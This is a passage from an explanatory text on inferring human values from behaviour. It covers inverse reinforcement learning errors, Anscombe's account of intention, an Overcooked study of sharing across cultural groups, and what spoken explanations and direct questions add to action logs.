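For example, suppose a medical treatment causes a patient 89 points of discomfort now and brings 100 points of benefit one step later. With a discount rate of 0.90, the treatment is worth −89 + 90 = 1, so the patient tends to accept it. A learner has the correct benefit but assumes a rate of 0.92. To explain the same choices, it must infer 91 points of discomfort, since −91 + 92 = 1. If a robot then uses this estimate with the correct rate, it values the treatment at −91 + 90 = −1 and advises against it. With 899 points of discomfort and 1,000 of benefit, an error of 0.002 in the rate would reverse the advice.

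These figures are chosen so that the points the treatment gains and loses nearly cancel. If it lost 50 points instead of 89, the same error would change its net value only from 40 to 38. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorem is about the worst case and suggest that limiting the set of candidate rewards might avoid it. It is difficult to limit the set without excluding the true reward.

A second theorem gives the same limit for errors in the transition function. Suppose that on a slippery floor, someone who steps right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The average reward is 1 if each move earns 1, and also if moving straight right earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2. These two reward functions can't be told apart from behaviour on the slippery floor, but on a dry floor, where stepping right always leads straight right, the first rewards the step and the second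 penalises it.

An action log helps more than film here because it shows what followed each action, so the learner can estimate the transition function. But the log does not record the discount rate, and an estimate from a finite log is never exact.

Some errors are harmless. If the learner has the wrong positive value for λ, it gets the scale of the reward wrong but still ranks all policies correctly.

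Steinhardt and Evans give a more everyday example of a wrong planner. Someone has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or never. After the person has waited six days, a learner that assumes rational choice with random errors is very confident that they don't care about the paper. Even when the person finishes it, the learner's estimate of how much they care is little higher than at the start. A learner that allows for people giving too much weight to the present never becomes confident that the person doesn't care. Both learners would reach the same conclusions from film of the person's desk as from a log of their actions, since either record shows which days they worked.

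Good predictions don't guarantee a good model of what someone wants. If a person does 99 days of boring work to achieve something on day 100, a learner that models them as enjoying the work will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) mentions two ways to improve the planner: adding detail by hand and learning it from data. The second needs some assumption about what people want, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

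### What counts as an action

A complete log also requires a decision about what counts as an action. When the pilot mentioned earlier hits an attacker by reflex, sensors on the pilot's arm could record the force and timing of the blow. A learner that treats the blow as a choice takes it as evidence about the pilot's values, while one that treats it as a reflex attributes it to the planner and learns nothing about the reward from it.

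Steinhardt and Evans point out that the learner can't tell from its data which explanation is right, because it never observes the mental processes that connect values to behaviour. Timing helps a little, since reflexes are fast. But trained responses can be fast too, and the pilot may have trained in self-defence to protect the passengers.

Even a deliberate movement can be hard to classify. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man working a pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. Millgram compares these descriptions of a single movement to nested Russian dolls. The movement may be intentional under some of them but not others, since the man may not know that the water is poisoned. *Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, gives a similar example of someone who knows that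 they are sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's.

A motor log of the man refilling the tank can be identical whether or not he knows about the poison. Using everyday labels in the log would not solve the problem, because somebody has to choose them. The learner may infer that he wants the household to have water if the label is "refills the tank", but that he wants them dead if it is "poisons the household".

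Anscombe suggests a way to tell the difference, similar to the earlier test of fixing a result and seeing who stops. A man who is pumping in order to poison the household can't keep that intention once he accepts that pumping won't poison them. Film of him learning that the poison no longer works would be as useful as a log.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Even with these problems, a learner can pick up differences in how groups of people treat others. In the University of Washington study *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), 300 US adults played a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino.

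In the first round, each participant controlled a chef with onions nearby. Another chef had to walk much further for onions and repeatedly signalled for help. The participants didn't know that a program controlled this chef. They could leave an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this took time they could have used to make their own soup. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. The averages clearly differed, but the groups overlapped a lot.

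The researchers extracted 2,958 short sequences, each from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. The player shared the onion in 476 of them. For each group, an algorithm adjusted a reward function until a program trained on it behaved like that group's players. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot scored 1, the other chef having an onion scored 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The program trained on Latino players' data also favoured sharing more in six new kitchen layouts.

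The researchers then used these scores in a different task, in which a program could keep money or give some to a poorer agent. The program with the Latino group's scores gave more often. This is weaker evidence that the learned values transfer, because the researchers decided by hand that having an onion corresponded to having money. They also didn't test whether people in the two groups would differ in the same way when giving money.

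The study supports learning from film as much as from action logs. The data included the players' actions, but the algorithm adjusted the reward by comparing how often the players and the program visited each state. Comparing visits was enough because the state recorded whether an onion was on the bridge, which revealed that someone had shared it.

Neither kind of record would show why people shared. They may have been kind, wanted the signals to stop, or thought both chefs were on the same team. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure participants' beliefs or intentions. Participants' pay did not depend on how many soups they made, so they lost little by sharing. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants. Sharing also depended on recent experience, as participants who received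 help in the second round shared more in the third. The scores therefore describe how these people played in one setting and may not measure a lasting cultural value.

### Values that never show in behaviour

A log of actions covers only situations that have arisen. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had the chance to show this preference, but we can guess it because a scorpion threatens other things they value, such as their health.

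He proposes that machines should infer values from other values in the same way. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x, given the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam would lose 100 points from catching flu and believes that a vaccine would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth 6 points to her, even if she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake.

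Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer that Miriam likes being vaccinated for its own sake. It would then predict that she would want the vaccine even if she were already immune, whereas under the formula the vaccine would then be worth nothing to her. A learner could also infer from her vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, and so predict that she would rather not sit next to a coughing colleague.

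A learner with only film could infer by the same reasoning that a shopkeeper who needs to earn a living would object to theft.

De Font-Reaulx argues for the proposal but doesn't test it experimentally. The proposal also depends on getting the basic values right, because any mistake in them will spread to later inferences. If Miriam's employer required the vaccination, it may not show that she worries about flu. A learner that adopted the opposed reward function would infer that she wants flu, and perhaps that she wants a scorpion too. If someone smokes because they wrongly believe it is harmless, even a correct inference doesn't settle whether a machine should help them do what they want now or what they would want if they knew the risks.

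### What explanations and questions add

People can also say what they are doing and why. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* describes how a series of "Why?" questions brings out the different descriptions of an action. The man at the pump may say that he is moving his arm to pump water, and doing that to refill the house's supply. His answers provide the descriptions the motor log lacks.

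If the man at the tank is a poisoner, he has a reason to lie about what he is doing. Suppose an innocent man always says that he is refilling the tank, and a poisoner says so 95% of the time. The answer then multiplies the odds that he is innocent by only about 1.05. An explanation is much better evidence when the speaker has nothing to hide. Suppose half of all customers who pick up the wrong box of medicine say so when they notice, while only 1% of other customers say they picked up the wrong box. Hearing a customer say this multiplies the odds of a mistake by 50.

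Speech does not remove the ambiguity between planners and rewards, because speaking is itself behaviour. Under the opposed pair, a customer who says "I want to pay" could be someone who wants to steal and always says the opposite of what they want. A learner can reject this explanation by assuming that people usually tell the truth about what they want, which is a modest assumption but not one it can learn from the log.

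A learner can ask people directly about situations that have never arisen, such as whether a robot may take medicine from a pharmacy without paying. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's answers about their own values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. They also describe research by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. When someone changes their mind, the learner has to decide which answer to use, and the later one isn't necessarily better.

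| Evidence | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Which of the listed actions the person took, and when | The list may leave out the description the person acted under, or the learner may have the wrong planner |
| Spoken explanation | What the person thought they were doing, and why | The person may lie, or may not know their own reasons |
| Direct question | Views on situations that have never arisen | The answer may depend on the order of the questions, or differ from what the person would do |

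Records of what people do and what they say are most useful together. If someone puts off writing a paper for six days, a log of their work suggests that they don't care about it. If they also keep saying they are worried about the deadline, procrastination becomes a more likely explanation. Film with sound could capture those remarks, but a keystroke log might show only six days without typing.
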